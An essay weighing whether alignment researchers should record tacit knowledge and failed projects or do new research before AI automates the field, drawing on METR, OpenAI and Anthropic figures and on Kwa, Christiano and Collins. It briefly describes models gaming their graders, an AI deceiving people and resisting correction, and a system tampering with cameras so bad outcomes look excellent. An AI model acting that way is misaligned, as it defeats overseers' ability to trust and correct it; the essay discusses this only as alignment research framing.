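# Writing up past alignment work or doing new research before AI automates the field

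## The choice, and how far AI already does alignment research

Alignment research is work on getting AI systems to have the aims and behaviour their makers and users intend. Many alignment researchers expect AI systems to take over most of this work within years. Someone who works 1,800 hours a year and expects the handover in two years has 3,600 working hours left before it. Researchers can use their remaining hours to do new research or to write down what they already know but have never recorded, such as how to get a certain kind of experiment to run, which ideas failed, and why one line of work looked more promising than another. The approach of automation changes how valuable each use is.

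The alignment problem comes from the way developers build AI systems. They train a large language model by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule, so the model may learn something other than what they meant to teach. For instance, it may learn to produce answers that look good to whoever grades them, whether or not the answers are right. Alignment researchers look for such failures, try to explain them, and develop training methods and checks against them. They spend much of their time programming and running experiments on models. Some study the computations inside a network, and a smaller group works on proofs about idealised agents or on arguments about what it would mean for a machine to be honest.

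Researchers usually follow a research agenda, which is a set of problems and methods that a person or group has chosen to pursue, with a view of why they matter. In automated research, AI systems choose, run and interpret most of the work, while people direct or check it. An AI system that only writes the code for an experiment a person designed does not count as automated research. In this field, a timeline is an estimate of when AI will be able to do most alignment research.

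New research aims to find out something the researcher does not yet know. Writing up means recording what a researcher already knows or has already tried. A record is any written or logged trace of past work that a later researcher, human or AI, can consult, so writing up covers not only papers but also memos on dropped projects, commented lists of bugs and recorded interviews. The weeks spent drafting a paper on a fresh result count as part of the new research, because anyone deciding whether to start the project has to allow for that time.

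### Where writing up ends and new research begins

The two uses of time overlap more than their definitions suggest. Suppose a researcher is writing a post-mortem on her failed attempt to prove that a certain training method cannot produce a deceptive model. While stating exactly where the argument broke, she discovers a new lemma showing that no proof of that form can work under her assumptions. Her morning still counts as writing up past work, because she set out to record the failure and would have thought the time well spent without the lemma. If she spends the next week generalising the lemma, that week is new research, even though she adds the results to the same document.

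Repeating one's own abandoned experiment can be part of writing up or new research, depending on why the researcher does it, even though the code and the table of results could be identical. A researcher who dropped an experiment two years ago may have lost the logs, and may spend a day rerunning it so that he can vouch for the number he reports. He expects the old answer, so the day is part of writing up. He may also rerun it on a current model because he suspects that the idea failed only because the earlier model was too weak. That is new research, because he doesn't know what will happen and wants to find out.

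Many surveys of a field only record existing work, but a survey can also be new research, depending on the author's purpose. An author comparing ten approaches sometimes finds that the case for her own does not hold up, and changes her agenda. She was still writing up past work if her aim was to give newcomers an overview, and the change of mind was a side effect. If she set out to decide which approach to spend the next year on, she was doing new research by reading. A good deal of conceptual alignment work is done this way. A survey can also turn from writing up into new research partway through, when an author who began by summarising starts reading in order to decide.

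Format is most misleading for a published negative result. It has a hypothesis, a method and a table, and a university will count it as research output. But time spent now on publishing an experiment that ended in 2024 is writing up, while time spent designing and running one this month is new research, even if the result is negative.

As a rough test, an hour is new research if it would have been wasted had the researcher learned nothing from it, and writing up if it would still have been worthwhile because somebody else can later learn from the record. The choice is therefore about the purpose of the next hour, not the kind of document it produces. Many hours serve both purposes, so they don't require a choice.

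The test also applies to writing research proposals for AI systems, which automation has made more attractive. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, suggests that some researchers might spend a meaningful part of their time writing proposals for AI systems to carry out later, instead of doing the research themselves. The suggestion suits work where many projects can run in parallel better than work where each step depends on the one before. Writing proposals counts as writing up if a researcher is recording ideas she has had for years, and as new research if she first has to think of better ones.

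### The state of automation in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Using a method introduced in its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR times people with the right expertise on a set of tasks, largely in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. The time a person needs strongly predicts whether a model will succeed, so METR can give each model a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human time, at which the model succeeds on half of its attempts. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a pace of roughly tenfold a year (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities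 are improving rapidly*, 2026).

The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from about 12 to about 62 hours.

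Horizons are shorter for work inside the AI companies, which is messier than a set of test tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. (An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor.) People had intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a human four to eight hours.

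On November 18, OpenAI published a follow-up with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives its main figures. Between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that agents finished without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight. Part of the gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed over the same months. Taken at face value, the figures show OpenAI's agents succeeding half the time on tasks of at most a few hours.

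That is far below 27 hours, and the technology writer Naam (2026) based a critique on the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Extrapolations from benchmarks put the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time at 33 times the figure he derived from OpenAI's internal data, and 41 times the figure from Google's. Part of the gap arises because METR's main tasks have clear instructions and checkable answers, whereas a researcher's request may be vague or even impossible to fulfil, an objection Naam discusses himself. The internal figures, which also rose quickly, are probably the better guide to the present for someone wondering how soon agents will take over real projects.

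*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by the research arm of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it counts lines and ignores their quality. In a separate test, the goal is to make the code that trains a small model run as fast as possible. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Claude averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025 and about 52-fold in April 2026.

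None of this shows directly that research as a whole moves faster. METR investigated that question from inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the recent rate of improvement on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as reported by The Rundown AI) and attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) gives a wider interval for capabilities overall, about 1.3 to 3, and says that METR's team had not expected a substantial speedup. Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The study also had no control group.

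These figures also concern AI development in general, of which alignment research is a small part. OpenAI's position is that an automated AI researcher can equally be an automated alignment researcher, and for the programming and the experiments this seems right. The most direct evidence is a project that Anthropic published in April 2026 and describes again in *When AI builds itself*. It asked whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a stand-in for people who must supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score has a floor, which is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and a ceiling, which is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. What counts is the share of the gap that a method closes:

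share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The winning result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

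### Carrying out research and choosing its questions

In the supervision project, agents did nearly everything except decide what to work on and what would count as success. The Apollo Research post describes this divide as one between "pipeline automation", in which AI systems run procedures that people designed, and "research automation", in which they take over growing parts of the research itself, including the ideas. When the post appeared, its author thought AI systems could already run many safety pipelines but was much more sceptical that they could come up with the ideas.

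OpenAI's September report divides the work more finely, sorting the output of the company's coding agents into six phases of AI research defined by the research group Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Between January and August 2026, agents produced more in every category, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total. The measure is crude because it counts tokens, the fragments of words that a model produces, and deciding to drop a project takes far fewer tokens than writing its code. OpenAI says more explicitly elsewhere in the report that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

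How well agents carry out engineering work also depends on the task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, in OpenAI's November figures, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model).

There is less evidence about models' judgement, and it is less favourable. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes METR's November update, which included tasks with no automatic check. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new evaluations of AI systems useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are close to the daily work of some alignment researchers. Models probably lag on these tasks because of how developers train them. Reinforcement learning,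 which rewards a model for success, works well where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take years to learn whether the choice was good.

People inside the companies also say that humans still have better research judgement, though they doubt this will last. The OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report complained about the agents' judgement and credited people with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said the company's agent Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. Anthropic says people still have the advantage "for now" in research taste, the ability to judge which questions, proposals and next steps are worth pursuing.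 The company leaves open whether present training methods can produce it, but cites its own test of next-step decisions as an early sign of progress.

The right choice for the researcher with 3,600 hours depends a great deal on how long AI systems stay strong at carrying out research but weak at choosing it. During that period, agents can produce many results for little money once somebody poses a question and specifies how to score the answer. Posing the question well still takes a person, or perhaps an AI system that has learned from a record of how people did it. If agents came to choose questions well without such a record, this human contribution would also stop being scarce, and there would be much less reason to write it down. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

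## What researchers know that their papers leave out, and why it stays unwritten

An alignment paper sets out a question, a method and a result. Researchers seldom publish the craft knowledge that made the method work, the attempts that failed, or their reasons for taking up or dropping an agenda. An AI system would need a record of these things to learn how people choose research questions. Researchers can write down some of this knowledge much more fully than the rest.

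### Craft, failures and reasons

Craft knowledge is knowing how to make research work in practice, such as which checks to run early and when to distrust a good number. In November 2023 the alignment researcher Thomas Kwa began a public log of his working days, *Thomas Kwa's research journal*. It describes a project on KataGo, a neural network that plays Go. To learn how the network plans, he tried to redirect it to pick the worst move instead of the best. Early runs looked promising because a small intervention produced moves that the network rated as nearly the worst possible. After about 14 days of work, he displayed the moves on a board and saw that the network was just playing in one of two corners. The remedy was to rerun the training with moves near the edge forbidden.

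Three weeks later he lost most of another week while testing a method for finding circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. He ran it on a small network whose known circuit has 11 connections. The method returned a circuit with only two, which scored almost perfectly. He suspected a bug and wrote many tests, but the result was correct. The method checks a connection by swapping in activity from a different input, and one component of this network gives the same output for every valid input, so swapping that output changes nothing. A paper would normally report the corrected experiments and leave out both detours.

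*My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (2025), a post by the blogger BorisTheBrave, describes three projects he tried and dropped during a sabbatical spent learning the field. Earlier work had found that language models add numbers by placing them on a helix, and he looked for a similar trick in multiplication. He found a direction in the model's internal activity that tracked the logarithm of a number, but removing it made no significant difference, so he had no good evidence that the model uses it. In another project, he trained small networks to memorise random true-or-false facts and found that they stored about two bits per parameter, which he later learned is a standard result. He also worked on a method that needs less computation to split a network's activity into interpretable features. He reduced the method's error by 10%, but stopped because he doubted that the features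 were good enough and had several other things to do.

Anyone using this record needs to know why each project stopped. The multiplication result is a reason to expect little from repeating that experiment, but the work on features stopped because of a crowded schedule, which is no reason to avoid it.

The reasons behind an agenda can be long and technical. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, wants a training method that avoids what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI system strategically deceives people and resists correction. Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, explains how he looks for one. He thinks of a method, tries to invent a plausible story in which it fails, and moves on if he succeeds. He tells three such stories:

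- **Human feedback.** People watch predicted videos of what an AI system's plans would lead to, and rate them. A system that understands the world better than the raters could find a plan that tampers with the cameras, so that a bad outcome looks excellent.
- **Iterated amplification.** The raters get AI assistants, which point out consequences they have missed. The system may have learned its picture of the world through a search too large to divide into pieces that assistants could handle. The raters then still cannot find out what happens off camera.
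- **Imitative generalisation.** The search covers only pictures of the world that a person can understand with help. The system might then settle on a very detailed physical description that predicts the video and contains nothing explicit about the things people care about.

Christiano noticed that his first version of the last story was impossible, because a computer cannot simulate in full detail a world that includes the computer itself. He fixed the story and concluded that the difficulty remained. Readers can check each step, and if they found a flaw in the story that led to a method being abandoned, they could return to that method.

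Reasons for leaving a research agenda are often more personal. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), Kwa looks back on a year with a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that worked on the theory of idealised agents. He went part-time after about six months because the project was not producing enough concrete problems to work on. A later conversation with an outside researcher exposed enough weaknesses in the plan that he would have left sooner if the conversation had happened earlier. Steven Byrnes, who studies how human social instincts work in the brain and what that implies for AI, reviews his own direction every year. In *My AGI safety research*, he says he turned from neuroscience to the technical alignment problem in 2025 because he sensed diminishing returns. His one-sentence explanation leaves out what gave him that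 sense.

### What nobody has said and what resists being said

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea that scientists rely on tacit knowledge, which they use without having put it into words, and perhaps without being able to. The sociologist Harry Collins studied it through fieldwork. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) followed the spread of a new kind of gas laser from a Canadian defence laboratory, which announced it in 1970. By the summer of 1971, Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or taken on somebody who had worked there.

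Researchers withheld some of the missing knowledge on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". British groups that feared losing ideas to larger rivals would answer a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteer nothing. But the laser builders also did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. Another laboratory found the machining impossible. A third had filed the shape roughly from templates, an American group had used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins reckoned that collaboration could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

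*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), a later study of physicists, divides the knowledge that scientists pass to each other in person into five kinds. The last column of the table applies these kinds to alignment research, where most of the work happens on computers.

| Kind of knowledge | Why a newcomer does not get it from the text | Could a record hold it? |
|---|---|---|
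| Concealed | The expert keeps it back, or the journal has no room | Yes, if the expert is willing |
| Mismatched salience | The expert does not realise that the newcomer needs telling, and the newcomer does not know what to ask | Mostly, if somebody interviews the expert |
| Ostensive | It takes pointing, showing or feeling | Often, with saved plots and outputs |
| Unrecognised | The expert does something without knowing that it matters | Only in a log that nobody has trimmed for relevance |
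| Uncognised | People do it without knowing how, as when they form a grammatical sentence | Not as rules, though perhaps as many examples |

Collins studied measurements of how long a sapphire crystal rings when struck. Until 1999 nobody in the West had got a quality factor (a measure of how slowly the vibration dies) much above 50 million, though a Moscow group had reported 400 million some twenty years earlier. A Glasgow group passed 100 million after visiting Moscow and twice hosting a Russian colleague. A book by the Russians had already mentioned that a fatty film on the thread holding the crystal mattered, but it could not convey how much fat to use. The Glasgow group learned that by watching their visitor draw the thread across his nose or behind his ear. They also learned patience from him, because he went on making tiny adjustments for days when they would have accepted a figure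 that stayed the same over a morning of runs.

Alignment researchers have an advantage over crystal physicists because their work seldom depends on physical details like the grease. Their code, settings and plots are already on a computer, and so is more and more of their reasoning, in conversations with coding agents. But they still need the patience. Kwa had a good score and no strong reason to doubt it, but he wasn't in the habit of looking at the moves before believing the number. Collins proposes that papers report how hard a result was to obtain, and an alignment researcher could do this in two sentences, giving the number of months and attempts that the first success took and the number it takes now.

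*Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, a long guide by the experimental researcher Ethan Perez, shows how much of the craft can be written down. Much of its advice is specific enough to follow. To get a model to do something, Perez advises sending it 10 to 100 messages by hand, then adding worked examples to the prompt, then drawing many answers and keeping the best, and only then training the model. Experiments that a researcher runs often should finish within about 16 hours, so that one can run overnight and the next can start the same day. He recalls that he and his colleagues had to change both the measure and the axes of their plot before they found a regular pattern in how often their attacks on a model's safeguards succeeded. Other passages describe an excellent researcher without explaining how to become one. Things "just work" when implemented by such a person, who also gets the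 right version of an experiment the first time. Perez thinks most people can come close to his standards with 6 to 18 months of practice, which suggests that the guide can reduce the practice a researcher needs but not replace it.

The MIRI project involved both tacit knowledge and knowledge that people could have written down but chose to conceal. The team's mentor, Nate Soares, kept most of his detailed ideas about AI from its members because he thought the ideas were too close to insights that would make AI systems more powerful. Members needed his approval to pass on anything he did share. Since the team's own ideas grew out of his, members found it hard to tell what they were free to publish, and Kwa says this discouraged them from sharing anything.

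Kwa had a different difficulty with Soares's method. It starts from two conflicting intuitions, that something is possible and that it is impossible, and works through cases and attempted proofs until the conflict resolves. Kwa felt fairly competent at working through the cases and proofs, but he never learned to come up with a fruitful pair of intuitions. He did not know how Soares did it, even after months in which the team talked with Soares for four hours a day, about one week in six. A colleague, Vivek Hebbar, remarked that someone can have enough feel for an unformalised problem to work on it and still be unable to pass that feel on. Another, Peter Barnett, thought that nobody could get Soares's picture of the alignment problem just from reading MIRI's publications.

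The method may not work very well, in which case the team had less to pass on than it supposed. The team's members say their project did not solve any part of alignment. But Jeremy Gillen, who joined later, found the mentoring on method extremely valuable and said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life. What he learned evidently depended on him as well as on the expert's willingness to explain.

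Even an author who works hard to state his reasons cannot fully explain some of his judgements. Christiano puts the chance that his problem is solvable at up to 50%, and says the figure comes largely from a "soup of optimistic intuitions". He lists several of them, including his own progress over ten years and his sense that theoretical problems surprisingly often yield either a solution or a clear account of why there is none. The list helps, but a reader could accept every item and still arrive at 20%. Research taste consists largely of such judgements, and *Research Taste*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where many of these researchers publish, calls it an intuition.

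Knowledge of this kind disappears with the people who have it, as Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 about nuclear weapons. If designers retire without training successors, their drawings and reports may not be enough, and a later generation would have to reinvent part of the work. Alignment researchers can lose such knowledge without retiring. Someone who spends two years directing agents instead of debugging experiments will forget much of what debugging taught her, and newcomers will have fewer chances to learn it.

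Some of what papers leave out is known to a community rather than to any one researcher. Collins takes this view of a good deal of tacit knowledge, according to Taber's review of one of his later books. BorisTheBrave began his memorisation project although a leading researcher had told him that the problem was "cursed". Researchers pass on warnings like this in conversation, and to judge one, a listener has to know who gave it and how often that person is right. A single author who writes down such a warning cannot easily record how much the field believes it.

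The kind of knowledge Collins considers hardest to pass on may be easier to pass on to AI than to people. His standard example is the ability to form acceptable sentences in one's own language, which he says people can pass on only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Language models acquired that ability from an enormous number of examples in text, without a statement of the rules. Similarly, a model might pick up research taste from a long series of recorded decisions, even if no researcher can explain her own. But trillions of words of written language are available for training, while public logs as frank as Kwa's are rare. A researcher who wants to pass on judgement would therefore do better to record many particular choices, including the options she rejected, than to write an essay on how she chooses.

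### How much published papers omit

Researchers have also measured how much of the craft knowledge that could be written down is missing from papers. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) used PaperBench, a test of whether AI agents can reproduce machine-learning papers. Experts had broken 23 papers down into 8,921 requirements that a reproduction has to meet. A language model compared each requirement with the paper's text and cited the passage it relied on. It judged 45.4% of the requirements fully specified, 50.2% partly specified and 4.4% absent.

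The omissions are mostly mundane. The largest group, 26.2% of all gaps, is missing hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training, such as the size of the update after each batch of examples. Vague descriptions make up another 21.9%. Papers were most complete on how to analyse results, with 60.6% of requirements fully specified, compared with 37.3% for writing the code and 5.4% for obtaining the data.

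The measurement has weaknesses. A model assigned the labels, with high confidence in only 64% of them. One paper accounts for 1,273 of the requirements, but this hardly affects the result, because the median paper scored 45.3%. More importantly, the model was given only the papers, and many authors also publish their code. In a separate test, agents given both the paper and the code could answer about two thirds of the questions about configuration and other practical details. The share of this knowledge that is unpublished is therefore well below half. Only a few of the papers concern alignment or interpretability, but experimental alignment research uses the same methods and much the same conventions.

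In another respect, the figure overstates how complete papers are. Experts stated all 8,921 requirements, so the count covers only knowledge that someone could put into words. It also covers only what a reader needs to repeat the successful experiment, so a paper could score 100% without mentioning any failed attempts or any reason for choosing its question.

Researchers leave these things out by convention. The biologist Peter Medawar complained in 1963 that the scientific paper misrepresents the thinking behind it, because its orderly progression from observation to conclusion hides the guesses and false starts. Liu and colleagues make the same complaint about machine learning papers, which turn a branching search into a linear story. The convention is useful to readers who only want the result, but someone who wants to continue the search would have more use for the omitted branches.

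### Do researchers write up too little?

A good deal of this knowledge is sayable and still unsaid. A common explanation is that researchers and their employers undervalue writing up, for reasons that have little to do with its worth:

1. The benefits of a record go mostly to people other than its author.
2. Credit goes to new and positive results.
3. So researchers write up less than would be useful to the field.

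The claim about benefits is broadly right, with exceptions. Perez keeps a running document of results for himself and for his weekly meetings. Kwa hoped that readers of his log would comment on his methods, and BorisTheBrave's post brought him detailed advice and an offer of introductions. But benefits to the writer are mostly a reason to keep private notes. A researcher who writes only for herself can leave out whatever she expects to remember, which a stranger would need to be told. In 2017, Chris Olah and Shan Carter used the term "research debt" for the labour that builds up in a field when researchers save themselves the effort of explaining ideas well and every newcomer has to work them out again.

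Collins's laser builders got no reward for helping others, and doing so helped their competitors. This is less of a problem for alignment researchers, many of whom chose the field because they want somebody to solve alignment. Perez tells junior colleagues to count it as a win when another group publishes their idea first. Alignment researchers should therefore give some weight to benefits to others. They keep work secret mainly because they fear speeding up dangerous AI, a concern that affects some kinds of work far more than others. Kwa came to think that his team had been too cautious.

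The claim about credit has better evidence, though most of it comes from other fields. Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits (2014) traced what became of each experiment in a known set of social science survey experiments, including the unpublished ones. Researchers were far less likely to write up an experiment that had found nothing than one with a strong result. Much of the loss therefore happened before any journal could reject a paper, perhaps because researchers expected rejection or lost interest. Liu and colleagues add that journals for negative results, and schemes in which journals accept a study before its results are in, failed because documentation remained a separate and unrewarded burden. They don't measure this, but it is consistent with the finding that researchers often left null results unwritten.

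On alignment forums, frank accounts of failure can earn some credit. The first commenter on BorisTheBrave's post strongly upvoted it and wished more people would write about their failures. He doubted that these projects counted as failed, because having a write-up and code put them ahead of most failed projects, and he asked about ones that had "died" earlier. He was also looking for embarrassing blunders and found none. So even in a friendly setting, the failures that get published are the presentable ones. In a follow-up, *My Minor AI Safety Research Projects (Q3 2025)* (2025), BorisTheBrave renamed such projects "minor" after complaints about the word "failed". He was also annoyed that his most popular post on the forum was a joke project that gave AI models a personality quiz. His main research that quarter was still unpublished, partly because the organisation he was working with sets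 a high bar for publication.

The conclusion needs more than these two claims. New research also benefits mostly other people, so the claim about benefits gives no reason by itself to favour writing up. What matters is how credit compares with value for a particular hour. Let V be what an hour is worth to the field and C the credit it earns, with a subscript w for writing up and n for new research. A researcher who simply follows credit will write up when C_w > C_n. The field would like her to write up when V_w > V_n. She neglects writing up that the field would have preferred only in the hours when

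V_w > V_n and C_w < C_n

Credit can be badly out of proportion to the value of the work without doing any harm. If an hour of writing up is worth half as much as an hour of experiments but earns a tenth as much credit, a researcher will run experiments, which is the better use of her time.

The argument is therefore strongest for the first hours spent writing about any one subject. Kwa's lesson about the corners fits in a paragraph and could save somebody days, and the half-hour spent writing it is worth more than most hours of experiments. The argument is weaker for a third week spent turning the same project into a polished negative paper. Researchers probably write too few short notes on dropped projects and too little about why they chose their agendas, but that doesn't mean they should write many more long documents.

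### Is the missing material worth reading?

A less flattering explanation for the silence is that most of what researchers leave unwritten isn't worth the time it takes to read. Perez considers even published papers "generally not very important", because running one's own experiments teaches more, though he makes exceptions for the start of a project and for closely related work. BorisTheBrave judged his memorisation result too small to deserve a proper write-up. Kwa feels that his team learned very little from the directions it abandoned, and readers would presumably learn even less. The author of the failed projects thanked the commenter for going through the details and said he hadn't expected anyone to. The commenter replied that he had only taken a quick look. He hadn't noticed until then that one of the code repositories was private.

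This objection holds when too few readers would make the same mistake. Suppose a note takes 20 minutes to read and would save a reader who was about to make the mistake a detour of 14 eight-hour days, or 112 hours. Reading it saves time on average if more than about one reader in 336 would otherwise make the mistake. A note on a common mistake easily meets that threshold, but a note on an odd failure in a narrow project does not. Readers also can't tell in advance which notes concern them. Reading a thousand such notes would take 333 hours, about as long as three of the detours, so researchers have partly been protecting one another's time by not publishing minor failures.

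AI readers change this calculation because a model can read a 20-minute note in seconds, for a few cents at most, and can go through a thousand of them before starting a project. That makes a note worth reading even if it has only a tiny chance of being relevant. A model could also look for patterns across minor failures. BorisTheBrave's follow-up, for example, describes a method for making a model pay more or less attention to parts of its instructions. The method looked promising at first but stopped working when he moved to a more advanced model. One such report means little, but a few hundred, more than any person would sit down to read, might show which kinds of technique tend to fail in this way.

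The reply answers the objection about readers' time, but other objections remain. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, and irrelevant material takes up some of that room. Liu and colleagues designed their format for research records around this limit, so that an agent opens only the parts it needs, but a person or program still has to sort the notes. Acting on a record can also do harm, even if the record is quick to read, because a wrong account of why an approach failed may keep a later researcher away from an approach that works. And writing still takes the author's time, whoever reads the result, although an AI reader may be able to use rough notes that would frustrate a person.

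Being quick to read also adds no value to a record whose contents are easy to get another way. The two-bits-per-parameter result was already in the literature, where a model could have found it. An agent that can rerun the multiplication experiment in an afternoon saves at most an afternoon by reading a note about the result. The reply is more persuasive for knowledge that no experiment can recover, such as the conversation that would have led Kwa to leave his project months earlier, or the ten years over which Christiano came to think his problem was solvable.

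## Which new results lose their value once AI does the research

If an agent will soon be able to run an experiment in an afternoon, a person has less reason to run it now. A result is overtaken if automated research would soon have reached it with little effort had no person produced it. A researcher who spends weeks on such a result only makes it available a little sooner, so some alignment researchers conclude that they should put the work off and do something else first.

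### The case for putting research off

Suppose a project would take a person six months, and automated research will later run ten times as fast. If she finishes just before automated research begins, she saves the automated researchers about 18 days. In general, if automated research runs k times as fast as a person, a result it would have reached anyway saves only 1/k of the time the person spent on it.

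Many results also do some good before the handover. A new test for deception, for instance, may catch a fault in a model that a company releases next month. Let u be the share of a result's value that people realise before automation. Automation cannot take this share away, but the remaining share, 1 − u, shrinks to 1/k of its size. Adding the two gives the discount factor d, the share of the work's value that survives the arrival of fast automated research:

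d = u + (1 − u)/k

If u = 0.2 and k = 10, then d = 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28, so the project is worth 28% of what it would have been worth without automation. If u = 0.8, the same speedup gives d = 0.82.

| Share realised before automation (u) | d if k = 2 | d if k = 10 | d if k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

Speedups beyond tenfold make little further difference, because d cannot fall below u. So a researcher who doesn't know whether the speedup will be tenfold or a hundredfold can still make a decision if she has a fair idea of how much good her result would do beforehand.

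The speedup depends on the project as well as the AI system, because agents often have to wait for people. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. If agents do four fifths of a project ten times as fast as a person, but the last fifth still takes a person as long as before, the project takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 28% of its former time, so k is about 3.6 rather than 10. With u = 0.2, the lower k raises d from 0.28 to 0.42.

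The formula also gives a day saved after automation the same value as a day saved now. The later day may be worth more, since safety researchers could then be trying to keep up with AI systems that improve very quickly. If each later day counts double, the second term doubles and 0.28 becomes 0.36.

The argument is older than language models. In a half-joking paper from 1999, five astronomers asked when it pays to wait for a faster computer. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. A calculation that would take N months on today's machine then finishes, after a wait of s months, at

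s + N × 2^(−s/18)

At first, each month of waiting delays the start by a month and shortens the computing by N × ln 2/18 months. Waiting therefore brings the result sooner only if N is more than 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. Astronomers with a 41-month calculation could wait a year, buy a new computer and still finish about three months earlier than if they had started at once. The threshold is proportional to the doubling time. If the speed of research doubled every six months, the threshold would be just under nine months.

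Research differs from the situation in these calculations in two ways. The astronomers keep using the computer they buy, whereas a researcher can start a project by hand and give the rest to agents once they are good enough, so starting early need not delay the finish. She also can't save her hours for later, though the astronomers can save their money. Putting off a project therefore makes sense only if she has something better to do in the meantime, such as another project or writing up past work.

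In 2014, the philosopher Toby Ord made a broader version of the argument in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He thought that specific research on a distant risk could easily have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. The early researcher might choose the wrong risk or approach, or do work that others would have done anyway or that later tools would make easier. Ord recommended spending the early years on work with longer-lasting benefits, such as choosing a better direction, improving skills and recruiting more people.

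Ord was writing when the median date for roughly human-level AI in a survey of experts was 2040. Someone who expects the handover in two years has a much clearer view of the systems she is worried about, so she is less likely to be working on the wrong problem. But her work is much more likely to get done anyway, or to be easier with later tools. She also has less time to benefit from new recruits. Ord's remaining reason for starting early was that some research consists of stages that must follow one another. He was least sure of this reason because the examples he knew from business needed a couple of years at most, but a couple of years is all this researcher expects to have.

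The case for delaying a project is strongest when AI agents will probably be able to do the work and nobody needs the result to use those agents safely. Much experimental work in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, may meet both conditions.

### Where agents already do better

Agents can already do some alignment research that comes with a clear score. In Anthropic's project on weak supervision, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% of the performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers. The agents had to train a model to judge which chat replies people prefer, using labels from a model an eighth of its size. They never saw the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server that returned a score, and they shared findings and code with one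 another. Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion. In a run without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers.

The human figure comes from two of the study's researchers, who spent seven days tuning four existing methods. They did not have 800 hours to invent new ones, so the gap overstates how much better the agents are at research. But the discount factor depends on how quickly and cheaply agents can reach a result, whether or not people could have matched it. The agents reached this one in five days for about $18,000.

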